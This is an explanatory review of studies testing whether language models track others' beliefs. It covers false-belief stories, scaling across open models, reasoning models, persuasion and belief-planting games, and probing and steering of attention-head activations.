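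Because the versions are balanced, a model would score only 50 percent if it always chose the last location mentioned, or if it always chose the box after "thinks" and the basket after "goes to get". But Sean "watches" Anna in one version and is "away" in the other, and a model might associate such words with locations without representing what Sean believes.

The main model in the study, GPT-3 text-davinci-002, was sensitive to what the character saw, and its accuracy was 74.5 percent. The 613 people whose answers the researchers kept scored 82.7 percent. The researchers had recruited 1,156 people and excluded 513 of them for wrongly answering at least one of two check questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. Among all participants who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1 percent, slightly below GPT-3's. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the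 check questions named neither location, which suggests that many participants weren't reading, so 82.7 percent is probably the better estimate of human accuracy, though it applies only to attentive readers. The size of the gap between people and GPT-3 depends on which estimate is used.

GPT-3 text-davinci-002 was also an awkward model for testing what a model can learn from text alone, because OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions. A summary of the study on the Cognitive Science Society's blog nonetheless calls language models "ideal guinea pigs" because everything they learn comes from exposure to language. The untuned model of the same size, davinci, got 60.4 percent right, and the smallest models were no better than chance.

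### The same stories with 41 open models

The replication, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* by Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), used the same 192 passages and human answers to test 41 models with public weights from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. After a correction for the number of tests, 14 models were sensitive to what the character had seen. Mean accuracy was 56.4 percent, not far above guessing. The best score was again 74.5 percent, from tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The base version was also among the top performers, which is better evidence than the GPT-3 result that next-word prediction can bring a model to this level without post-training.

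Models scored about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a reliable difference once the researchers accounted for size. The best model scored about 8 points below people, but scores vary too much around the trend to conclude that another tenfold increase would close the gap. OLMo 2 13B beat the 32-billion-parameter model from its own family, and seven larger models that the researchers tested separately, with up to 72 billion parameters, scored between 57.8 and 73.4 percent. All seven were sensitive to what the character saw.

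The tuned models might have been at a disadvantage, since their developers had trained them to answer questions and the test required them to finish a sentence. Rephrasing the test as a question raised their average from 59.4 to 62 percent, but the best of them did not improve.

### Whether model probabilities account for human answers

Accuracy shows whether models do as well as people, but not whether the information in their probabilities could account for what people do. For this, Trott and colleagues used a statistical model of the human answers. In simplified form it is

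$$\log \frac{P(\text{old})}{P(\text{new})} = a + bL + cK + \dots$$

The left-hand side is the log odds that a person names the object's old location. $L$ is the language model's log odds for the same passage, $K$ records whether the character saw the move, and the dots stand for the other features of the passage. If $L$ already contained everything that makes people sensitive to the character's knowledge, adding $K$ would not improve the fit, and the language model's probabilities would "explain away" the human effect.

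This did not happen with any of the 41 models. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much $K$ improves the fit, ranged from 123.6 to 195.4, and anything above about 4 is significant by the usual standard. GPT-3 had failed the same test, as did the seven larger models. Trott and colleagues infer that human reasoning about beliefs may well depend on something beyond language statistics, such as social interaction or innate biology.

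That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the test is weak evidence for it. Suppose a language model tracked Sean's knowledge exactly as people do, but its probabilities also depended on how often books appear in boxes in its training text. $L$ would then be a noisy measure of what the model tracks, so $K$ would still improve the fit. The test shows that these probabilities leave out something that matters to people, but the missing information could still be present in text, and even in the model's activations.

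Passing would also be ambiguous, because a model could pass either by reasoning about beliefs or by learning a rule about the word "watches". Suppose a model's log odds ($L$) were 5 whenever the character missed the move and −5 whenever he saw it. Whether he saw it ($K$) could then be determined from $L$ alone, so $L$ would fully account for the effect of $K$ on human answers in either case.

### What the word "thinks" gives away

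One feature of the human answers looks like something people could learn from text. If a friend says "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", you may suspect that it isn't, since someone who agreed with Sally would probably have said "knows". Linguists call "know" a factive verb because it presupposes that what follows is true, while "think" is non-factive. Writers would therefore tend to use "thinks" where a belief is doubtful or wrong, and learning this pattern would help a network predict their words.

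Trott and colleagues had seen such an effect in GPT-3 and looked for it in people. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "thinks" than after "goes to get", even when the character had watched the move and so knew the new location. The size of this effect in people was at the 49th percentile of the 41 models. But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. Word statistics could therefore account for the size of the "thinks" effect in people, though people might also produce it by reasoning about why a speaker chose that verb.

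Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on the same passages and found that the verb had a large effect on which stories models got right. "Thinks" helped when the character had a false belief and hurt when the belief was true. Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training are especially informative when converted from accuracy into how often each model chose the old location:

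| Parameters | "thinks", missed the move | "thinks", saw the move | "goes to get", missed the move | "goes to get", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

A perfect model would have 100 percent in both "missed" columns and zero in both "saw" columns. After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the old location for 81 percent of characters who had watched the object move. Anyone who tested it only on false beliefs with "thinks" would see 94 percent accuracy and greatly overestimate its abilities.

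Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The table suggests that larger models choose the old location more often overall, which lowers their accuracy when the character saw the move. They also distinguish better between characters who saw the move and characters who didn't. Averaged over the two endings, the smallest model chooses the old location 3 percentage points more often when the character missed the move, and the larger models do so 15, 28 and 46 points more often. For people with an accuracy of 82.7 percent, the difference would be about 65 points. So the largest model is the most sensitive to what characters know, even though it does worse on true beliefs than the 7-billion-parameter model.

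The two studies don't fully agree. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy in this table averages 64 percent, while its base version was among the top performers in the 41-model study, where the best score was 74.5 percent. The researchers computed word probabilities differently and may have used versions from different points in training. Such a large difference on identical stories is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points between models.

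Post-training changed the pattern without removing it. Across the 17 models, instruction tuning raised overall accuracy and partly corrected the errors on false beliefs after "goes to get". Further training for step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy but made those errors worse. Because the test uses the probability of the next word, a reasoning model cannot write out its steps before answering, so the results may understate what such a model can do.

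To test whether wording drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They averaged the difference between its activations for passages ending with "thinks" and for the same passages ending with "goes to get", then added this average difference while the model processed a story they had left out of the average. In stories ending with "goes to get", the addition made the model more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones, much as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting the difference in true-belief stories that contained "thinks" improved accuracy. This is good evidence that something about the two endings drives the answers. But the endings differ by more than a single verb, and the researchers didn't check whether the intervention also changed the model's answers about the object's real location.

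### Five other kinds of test

False-belief stories cover a small part of theory of mind. Jones, Trott and Bergen, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, put them together with five other tasks in a battery called EPITOME and gave it to people and to the same GPT-3 model. The results are historical now, as OpenAI has long since retired that model, but they show how uneven such abilities can be:

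| Task | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Where a character with a true or false belief will look | 74% | 83% |
| Beliefs about beliefs, up to seven levels deep | 73% | 85% |
| Characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Why someone says something they don't literally mean | 83% | 86% |
| Whether a remark is a request, given what the speaker knows | 50% | 62% |
| What "some" implies, given what the speaker knows (two experiments) | 25%, 45% | 56%, 72% |

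GPT-3 did well at explaining characters in stories. It did worst when it had to infer what a speaker meant from what the speaker knew. For instance, "it's cold in here" can be a request to turn on the heater, but it probably isn't one if the speaker knows the heater is broken. People were less likely to call such a remark a request when the speaker knew about the problem. GPT-3 called every remark a request, so it scored exactly 50 percent. Among the four untuned GPT-3 models, larger ones were reliably better on false beliefs but not on this task.

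In *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024), people and GPT-3 chose which of two continuations fitted a story. The continuations described nested beliefs, such as that Megan knows that Stephen knows that Elaine knows something about Bernard. GPT-3 did about as well as people up to four levels of nesting and worse beyond that, while people stayed above chance at all seven. Control questions had the same depth but were about relations such as possession, and GPT-3 was close to perfect on those even at level seven, so long chains of relations alone can't explain its trouble with beliefs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people draw on resources other than word statistics for this kind of reasoning. It is at least as plausible that the training text contained too few deeply nested beliefs for a model of GPT-3's generation to learn from.

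### When the ability appears in training

Researchers can use checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training, to see when an ability appears and what comes before it, as psychologists do with children. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did this with published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The model passed 80 percent on a broad test of grammar within its first 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the belief stories. Its grammar score then stayed stable, while its accuracy on the belief stories went up and down.

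In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared OLMo 2 with the Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text or less. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its larger amount of training text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pre-training. This suggests that a model needs both size and a lot of text, which might also explain why the amount of text had no reliable effect of its own in the 41-model study. The two families also differ in other ways, including the kind of text they were trained on, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of quantity.

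Rivière and colleagues also asked where the object had been at the start and end of each story. OLMo 2 13B learned to answer these questions before it learned to predict where characters would look, and it answered them more accurately. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events.

Questions about the other character produced much odder results. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. "Marta thinks the wine is in the" should end in "fridge" because Marta put it there herself. But across the stories, the word "thinks" led the model to favour the old location even for the character who had moved the object. This error was larger when the character who first placed the object had a false belief, as if the model partly attributed David's belief to Marta. The model could usually identify who had moved the object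 to its new location, but it tended to name the same person when asked who had put it in the old one.

These errors matter more for the encoding claim than a few points of accuracy, because a model that represents David's belief has to link it to David. A model that passes with "David thinks" and fails with "Marta thinks" may have learned only that stories of this shape usually end at the old location. It could also encode both beliefs and mix them up when it produces an answer, and its answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

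### From models back to children

The failures don't show that text contains too little information. The open models in these studies have at most 72 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, which they think might well do better. A system that learned from text in some way other than next-word prediction might also learn more from the same sentences. Children have more than sentences to learn from, since a child who hears "she thinks it's in the box" can also see the box, the speaker's face and the person who is mistaken.

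Success wouldn't show how children learn, either. Using estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, Trott, Jones and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 had been exposed to about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old. But children begin to pass these tests at four, when they have heard perhaps 12 to 44 million words. GPT-3's 200 billion words are roughly 4,500 to 17,000 times as many. The researchers point out that a larger network might need less text, and that the adult human neocortex has roughly 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. They also warn against taking such comparisons too literally, because synapses and parameters aren't equivalent.

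A language model's success on a false-belief test counts against the strong claim that no learner could answer these questions without an innate capacity for reasoning about minds or a social life of its own. This holds only if the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Someone who is sure that a text-only system can't attribute beliefs will take its success as evidence that the stories are flawed, and Trott, Jones and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out that possibility.

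The checkpoint studies have the same weakness as the evidence from deaf children. As training continues, a model is trained on more sentences with "thinks that", but also on more text of every other kind. In a counterpart to Hale and Tager-Flusberg's experiment, researchers would train two otherwise identical models and remove mental-state language from the training text of one. No known study has done this. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for a narrower version, which would remove stories in the Sally-Anne format and test whether the same response patterns still appear. Removing the verbs would be harder, because novels rely on "thinks", "wants" and "knows" to tell much of their plots. Researchers would have to replace those passages with other text of similar length and difficulty. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a difference between the models came from the missing mental-state words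 or from worse stories in the training text.

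## Whether success survives changed wording and practical use

The studies of word probabilities mostly used open models of moderate size, but the public dispute over theory of mind started with the commercial models of 2023. That year Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, circulated *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which compared the models' answers on false-belief stories with those of children in earlier studies. Hu and colleagues report that in the version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in these models without anyone designing it, or the classic tests don't measure it.

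Some of his stories were about misleading labels. For example, a character finds an opaque bag full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied by making small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. GPT-3 passed the original tests but failed on changes like this.

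Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a wider set of tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Models failed on stories written to trick them, which suggested that shallow rules could explain their earlier successes. James Strachan and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2024, when they compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection.

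### Matching answers or matching the computation

Both camps could be right if, as Hu and colleagues suggest, they were testing for different things. Most of the favourable studies show that models give the same answers as people, while most of the unfavourable ones use altered stories to argue that models don't compute their answers the way people do.

If people and a model answer the same story differently, they must process it differently, but they needn't differ in how they reason about minds. For example, a model could fail the transparent bag story because it doesn't connect transparency with being able to see inside. Hu and colleagues warn that stories designed to trip models up may end up testing general reasoning.

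Which standard to use depends on the purpose. A company that wants an assistant to detect what its users don't know only needs the answers to be correct, including in new situations. A psychologist who wants to use the model as a theory of how people think also needs it to reach those answers the way people do.

### Which early failures have gone

Many recent models are post-trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports how several of these "reasoning models" did on the standard tests. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini all scored perfectly on three versions of the Sally-Anne story. On stories about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok 3 mini made a mistake. In 2023, most models had done worse than children aged seven to ten on some tests from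 the same battery.

Newer models may have trained on Ullman's altered stories, which are freely available online. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote 14 new ones on the same principles. A model got one point for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half a point if it came close or corrected itself when they asked why. Adding up their scores by type of story gives this:

| Model | Ten other stories | Two with transparent containers | Two with objects on something, not in it |
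|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the early failures no longer occur. Reasoning seems to help, since Claude scored three points lower on the ten easier stories with reasoning switched off. Nearly every model failed the other four stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is lying in the open, so Adu should see it when he comes back. In its written reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

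De Haan and colleagues argue that these stories are hard because they require picturing the scene. Claude's reasoning fits at least as well with an explanation they reject, that Claude recognised a familiar kind of test and gave the usual answer. They also tested only models, and some people would probably say that Adu heads for the chest before he notices the flower, so it's unclear how far below human performance these scores of zero are.

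Another weakness appears when a test includes enough true beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, including these for OpenAI's o3-mini, which lets users choose how much reasoning it does:

| Reasoning effort | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
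| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

More reasoning improved o3-mini's results on false beliefs, but it may only have made the model likelier to treat any character as mistaken, without making it better at telling who was. If every wrong answer named the other location, then at low effort the model chose the object's old location for 62.5 percent of characters with false beliefs and 34.5 percent of those with true ones, a difference of 28 points. The difference would be 29 points at medium effort and 28 at high effort. The larger models in the 192-passage studies had a similar bias towards the old location. A related model, o1, was an exception. As its effort increased, its accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37 to 49 percent, while its accuracy on false ones stayed above 95 percent.

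Models of this generation were also inconsistent. In the FANToM benchmark, models answer several questions about a conversation in which some participants miss part of what the others say. On the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly, GPT-4o scored 11.1 percent, o1-preview 44.4 percent and o3-mini at high effort 1.9 percent.

### Why some passes and failures mean little

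A model that has read hundreds of discussions of the Sally-Anne test could pass it from memory. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) tested this with a program that generates random stories. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 answered the original Sally-Anne story correctly every time. On random stories with the same number of events, GPT-4 scored 75 percent and DeepSeek R1 scored 87 percent. Familiarity probably explains much of the gap, though random stories may also be harder to follow.

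Hu and colleagues describe a process they call "training away", in which companies keep updating their models on material that includes the latest tests. A model that failed the transparent bag story then passes it and looks more sophisticated, although it handles other stories as it did before. Outsiders usually can't check what was in a commercial model's training data, so passing a published story becomes weaker evidence of general ability each year.

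A model can also pass a story it has never seen by using a shortcut. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that Sally's search can be predicted from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The rule doesn't involve beliefs, yet it gives the right answer in all three versions of Sally's story in the opening section's table, including the one with the photograph. To distinguish use of this rule from reasoning about beliefs, a story has to give someone a belief by some means other than seeing the object. If a friend phones Sally to say that the marble is now in the box, the rule still predicts that she will look in the basket, but she should look in the box because she now believes the marble is there.

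A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has tracked a character's beliefs correctly. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, a friend tells Jake that a shoe box contains toys and that he should ignore the label. Jake, who loves shoes, believes him. The model then has to say whether it is true that Jake is delighted when he finds the box and reads the label. R1's written reasoning concluded that Jake knew about the toys and so had no reason to be delighted. But it then treated the statement it was supposed to judge as part of the story, and R1 answered "true". The answer alone would suggest that R1 had lost track of what Jake believed. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reaches its answer, but here it suggests that R1 misunderstood the question.

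### A matched question without the mind

A test can allow for general difficulty by asking two questions about the same story, one about a mind and one about events. Getachew and Saparov's program can generate such pairs because it controls who is in which room at every step. In a simplified version of their design, Alice, Bob and Charlie are in a room together, and the others see Alice leave for room 2. Later Charlie meets her in room 3, and she then goes to room 4 alone. The question about minds is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The answer is room 2, because Bob doesn't know about the later meeting. The question about events is where Alice went when she was in the same room as Bob and Charlie, which is also room 2. A third version replaces the people with objects that someone moves.

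In the 2026 revision of their study, Getachew and Saparov gave each model 100 stories, each with 100 events. Every model did far worse on the question about minds. GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored only 9 percentage points apart on it. In a separate check, 12 students averaged 96 percent on questions about minds in stories from the same program.

However, the two questions aren't perfectly matched. The question about events specifies which meeting matters, but the model has to work that out to answer the question about minds. Working out who saw what is arguably a large part of theory of mind, but it also requires searching through 100 events, and a long search could cause errors even in a story without any minds in it.

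Some of the results also seem to conflict with the researchers' view that how well a model understands events sets an upper limit on its theory of mind. GPT-5.4 got 19 of the questions about events wrong, but answered the matching question about minds correctly in 10 of those cases. If the question about minds only added a step to the question about events, a model that got the events wrong should rarely get the minds right. Some of the correct answers may have been luck, or the wording of the questions about events may have caused some of the errors.

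In related experiments, models often failed by giving no answer about beliefs. GPT-4 most often replied that it didn't have enough information, even though its instructions said that the story contained enough to answer every question. R1 went through the events one by one, lost its place, started again and ran out of space before it reached an answer. When models did name a wrong room, it was most often the first place where the characters had met. That looks like a real shortcut. o3-mini did best of all the models tested on beliefs about locations alone, but worst on beliefs about beliefs, where it relied heavily on this shortcut.

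Getachew and Saparov also tested goals, which most studies neglect. They generated stories in which one character keeps following another from room to room, and asked the models whom he was trying to follow. Every model had its lowest score on this task. Good results on belief tests alone may therefore overstate how well a model would predict behaviour.

### When the mistaken person is the user

In most tests, the person with the false belief is a character in a story, but a chatbot more often has to deal with a mistaken user. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called KaBLE to test whether models distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. One type of question states a belief in the first person and asks whether the speaker holds it, such as "I believe that people use only a tenth of their brains. Do I believe that?" The correct answer is yes,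 even if the belief is false.

A later version of the work, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o was right 98.2 percent of the time when the user's belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

A score of 14.4 percent on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so R1's errors must have been systematic. It may have treated the question as a request to check the fact, and answered no because people use more than a tenth of their brains. Post-training would encourage this if it rewards models for correcting false claims. This explanation would also fit the 2024 results on Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard, where models averaged 80.7 percent on questions about other people's beliefs and 54.4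 percent on first-person ones, since a model that can't attribute false beliefs should have trouble with both.

If that explanation is right, these failures are weak evidence about whether models can represent a false belief, but they still matter in practice. When a patient says that she believes antibiotics cure flu, a medical assistant should correct her, but it also needs to record that she believes it, because her belief will affect what she does with her prescription. Suzgun and colleagues also found that models lack a robust grasp of the principle that people can only know what is true. A model that doesn't apply this principle might say that Sally knows her marble is in the basket.

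### Choosing what to reveal

Moore and colleagues wanted a test that someone could pass only by finding out what another person thinks and wants, and then acting on it. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, which makes nine facts, and the target doesn't know four of them. It initially prefers C. It would prefer B if it knew all nine facts, but it will choose A if it learns only a particular two of the missing four.

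In one scenario about AI policy, the target likes fast development, safety and public trust. The persuader wins by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. It loses if it reveals nothing. It also loses if it reveals everything, because the target then learns that B both speeds up development and increases public trust, and switches to B.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the best option given its preferences and what it had learned. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. In the "revealed" condition, persuaders could see what it knew and wanted. In the "hidden" condition, they had to ask. Later experiments used human targets, first with preferences the researchers assigned and then with their own. These are the percentages of games that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders won:

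| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. Revealing facts at random would win at most about one game in ten against the bot. In these games, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. Moore and colleagues infer that o3 has learned associations between mental states and behaviour, while people also understand mental states as causes that they can act on.

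The 65 percent suggests a narrower conclusion. Once o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted, it was good at choosing what to reveal, which requires predicting how a new fact will change the bot's choice. It was weaker at asking the right questions and waiting for the answers. Moore and colleagues accept that poor planning over several steps or the bot's unhelpful manner could explain this. Oddly, people also did no better when the game showed them what the bot was thinking, perhaps because some ignored that part of the screen.

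With human targets, o3 won at least as often as human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. The 94 percent comes from 18 games, and the researchers had to exclude about 60 percent of the trials in the last two experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's own preferences. Human targets were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they wanted. They could also accept a proposal that was as good for them as their first choice, whereas the bot kept its first choice in a tie.

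Moore and colleagues then calculated how the bot would have responded to the messages that persuaders sent to people with assigned preferences. In the hidden condition, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have won 2 percent of the games. Human persuaders, like o3, weren't using the careful disclosures that the bot required when they were persuading other people. So success at persuading people is poor evidence of theory of mind, in humans as much as in models.

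### Arranging what people see

A model can also influence beliefs without saying anything. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a list of beliefs to produce in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model could bring both of them there, take Liam out and then move Ava somewhere else. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the characters ended up with those beliefs, and asked the model about it. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, their counts give these success rates:

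| Model | Answering every question correctly | Producing every belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The first four models score almost the same on the questions, but GPT-5 does far better than the others when it has to act. It was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, all of whom had first passed two simple versions of the task. Its answers to the questions were also poor predictors of its success in acting. GPT-5 produced the beliefs in 82 percent of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly, and in 73 percent of the others. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models to act may make them better at tasks in that format.

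This ability is more practical than answering questions about Sally, and GPT-5's score is high. But the characters do whatever the model tells them and believe whatever they last saw, so the shortcut that solves Sally's story would also help a lot here. The model has to plan with that shortcut, which is harder than applying it once, but it never has to find out what a character already believes. o3 had to do that in the hidden condition of the persuasion game.

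Slater and colleagues also set the same tasks in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. GPT-5's success rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across the settings, compared with about 2 for people. The researchers suggest that models may depend more on associations between words and less on one general ability. But each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks. If the tasks were independent, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 4 points at GPT-5's success rate, so the difference is weak evidence that the setting affects GPT-5 more than it affects people.

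## Finding characters' beliefs in a model's activations

A model can track a character's belief correctly but misinterpret the question, or it can reach the right answer by a shortcut without tracking the belief. Researchers have therefore begun to look for representations of beliefs in the model's activations, first with probes and then with interventions.

### Noor and the oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) took both steps with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. One version says that Noor sees the swap, and the other says that she doesn't. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four combinations:

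| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They recorded the activations of attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. Mistral-7B has 1,024 of them. For each head, they trained one probe to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether the character believed it. Both were logistic regressions:

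$$\hat{y} = \sigma(xW + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the head's activation $x$ by a weight from $W$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability.

Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true, most accurately in the middle layers. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting the character's belief, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 percent of the time.

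Mistral's own answers were much less accurate than those probes. When Zhu and colleagues asked it two-choice questions about what characters believed, it answered correctly for 95 percent of true beliefs and 33 percent of false ones. Its answers mostly matched what was true in the story, as one would expect if it encoded characters' beliefs but rarely used the encoding.

In 2024, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues probed models of several sizes and found that they could read characters' beliefs more accurately from larger models and from fine-tuned ones. Post-training may therefore contribute to these encodings. Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording, so the encodings may not meet the requirement that a representation hold up in new cases.

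### Could the probes be reading single words?

The two versions of Noor's story differ only in whether she "sees" or "does not see" the swap. A probe can't tell whether she believes a statement from the word "not" alone, because in each version she believes one statement and rejects the other. The milk named in the statement isn't enough by itself either, because she believes the almond statement in one version and rejects it in the other.

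A linear probe can add up evidence from separate cues, but it can't make the meaning of one cue depend on another. If a head encoded only these two cues, each independently of the other, a probe on that head could get at most three of the table's four rows right, or 75 percent. Probes on the best heads exceeded that, so the network had probably already combined what Noor saw with the content of the statement. But the margin may be small, and picking the best of a thousand heads inflates the score.

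The network could still pass by learning a more complex shortcut, that "does not see" means the earlier drink is the right answer. That rule is correct in every row of the table and involves no beliefs. One way to distinguish it from tracking beliefs is a story in which Noor doesn't see the swap but her coworker mentions it a minute later. The rule then gives oat milk, while Noor believes it is almond milk. The rule would also fail in a story where she sees the swap but does not see the customer leave.

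If a probe trained on the original stories reads beliefs, it should also work, without retraining, on stories that don't follow the same template. A probe that fails this test would be like the truth probes that failed on negated sentences. Adding more stories from the original template can't provide this evidence.

Zhu and colleagues checked which words in a story most affected the directions their probes had found. These were the words describing the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character saw that event. This is reassuring because an inference about Noor's belief should depend on most of these words, but the rule about "does not see" would also depend on several of them.

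### Pushing the answer towards a false belief

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can push activations along it while the model works on its answer. In simplified form, the change to a head is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma_\theta\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma_\theta$ is how much activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Zhu and colleagues did this to the heads whose probes had been most accurate, in Mistral and in a DeepSeek model of the same size. They compared several directions, including one from a probe trained to recognise all four rows of the table. That direction corresponds to the last row, where the character believes the statement and it is false.

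| Push towards | Mistral: true beliefs | Mistral: false beliefs | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true beliefs | DeepSeek: false beliefs | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| A random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "The character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| "It is false" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
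| "The character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The "both" columns give the share of stories where the model was right about both versions. This share matters because a push could simply make the model treat every character as mistaken, a bias that several larger models showed in the behavioural tests. In Mistral, the last push nearly doubled the share, so the model became better at distinguishing characters who saw the change from characters who didn't. In DeepSeek, accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points and the model answered more questions correctly overall, but the share stayed at about 38 percent.

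The push towards "the character believes it" hardly changed anything, although probes had used that same direction to predict the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger signal for the facts may have overwhelmed the push. It is also possible that the model doesn't use that direction. A probe is trained only to predict its labels, so it can find a direction that later layers don't depend on.

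The pushes that worked in Mistral all weakened the signal that the statement was true, so they may have worked by damaging the model's record of what was in the pitcher. Asking the model during the push what the pitcher really contains could test this. If the record is intact, the model should still answer almond milk.

The last direction did carry over to other kinds of questions. Zhu and colleagues found it using questions about beliefs, then applied it to questions about what characters would do next, where Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 30 to 40 percent. On questions about the belief behind an action, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22 to 38 percent, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91 to 73 percent. This is some evidence for a common representation of belief, though all three kinds of questions use stories from the same dataset.

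### When the probe is a language model

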